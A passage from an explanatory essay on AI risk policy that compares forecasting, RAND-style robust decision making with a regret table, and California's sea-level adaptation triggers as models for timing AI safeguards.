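Forecasts can change the events they predict. A government that expects a dangerous capability in 2027 may slow its development until 2029, making the forecast look alarmist. The same forecast might instead attract investors and bring the date forward. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating which policies they assume, as the AI Futures Project does when it excludes a deliberate slowdown. But scoring only the forecasts whose assumptions held can also mislead. If governments intervene mostly when progress is fast, the cases left to score will be the slow ones, and good forecasters will seem to have expected capabilities too early. Forecasting what AI systems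 can do separately from the harm they cause also helps. Better defences against cyberattacks should reduce the harm, but they usually won't stop companies from building models that can attack.

### Plans that need fewer probabilities

Sometimes nobody can give a credible probability distribution. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* gives the example of cyberattacks, where policymakers may know that AI helps attackers but not how much more frequent or severe the attacks will become.

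Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Analysts start with a few possible plans and use a computer model to test each one in many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

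A common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's cost and the lowest cost of any available plan in the same future. The table shows the costs of three plans when *k* = 9.

| Safeguard ready in | Arrival in 6 months | Arrival in 24 months | Arrival in 60 months | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 18 | 54 | 18 |
| 11 months | 45 | 13 | 49 | 45 |
| 24 months | 162 | 0 | 36 | 162 |

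The six-month plan has the smallest maximum regret, and nobody had to agree on a probability to find this. But the result depends on which futures the analysts include. Without the first column, the 24-month plan has no regret. Arrival within six months had only about a 1% chance under the lognormal forecast, so treating it the same as the other futures is a strong judgement. With this method, people argue about which futures to include rather than how probable they are. That may still be an improvement, because they can discuss what would make a plan fail without first settling how likely it is.

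Planners can also tie action to measurements. The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) recommends adaptation pathways, in which communities agree on a series of steps and take each one when the sea reaches a set level. In one example from San Francisco Bay, once the sea has risen half a foot, planners start acquiring land for marshes to move into, so that the land is ready before the rise exceeds two feet. Even in the guidance's highest scenario, that gives them more than 25 years to prepare the land.

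AI planners would have far less time. If a dangerous ability doubles every 131 days, a safeguard that takes six months to build needs a trigger at 38% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 89 days, the trigger has to be at about 24%. Setting a trigger therefore still requires a forecast of the pace, with a quantile that reflects how harmful a delay would be. But the forecast has to cover only the six months of building work, so forecasters can check its errors much sooner than those of a ten-year forecast.

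The trigger should also allow for measurement error. If tests might understate a model's ability by a factor of two, the government should start building the safeguard when measured ability reaches about 12% of the dangerous level. It will then sometimes build the safeguard years early, which is acceptable for something cheap to maintain but not for a ban.

California combines these approaches according to how far ahead a project must be planned. For decisions that matter only until 2050, when its scenarios range from 0.5 to 1.2 feet, the council recommends analysing a single middle scenario. For 2150, when the range is 1.3 to 11.9 feet, it prefers pathways that communities can change over time. An AI equivalent would use quantiles based on past errors for the next year or two and agreed triggers for anything later. The switch to triggers should come sooner if the pace of progress becomes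 harder to predict.
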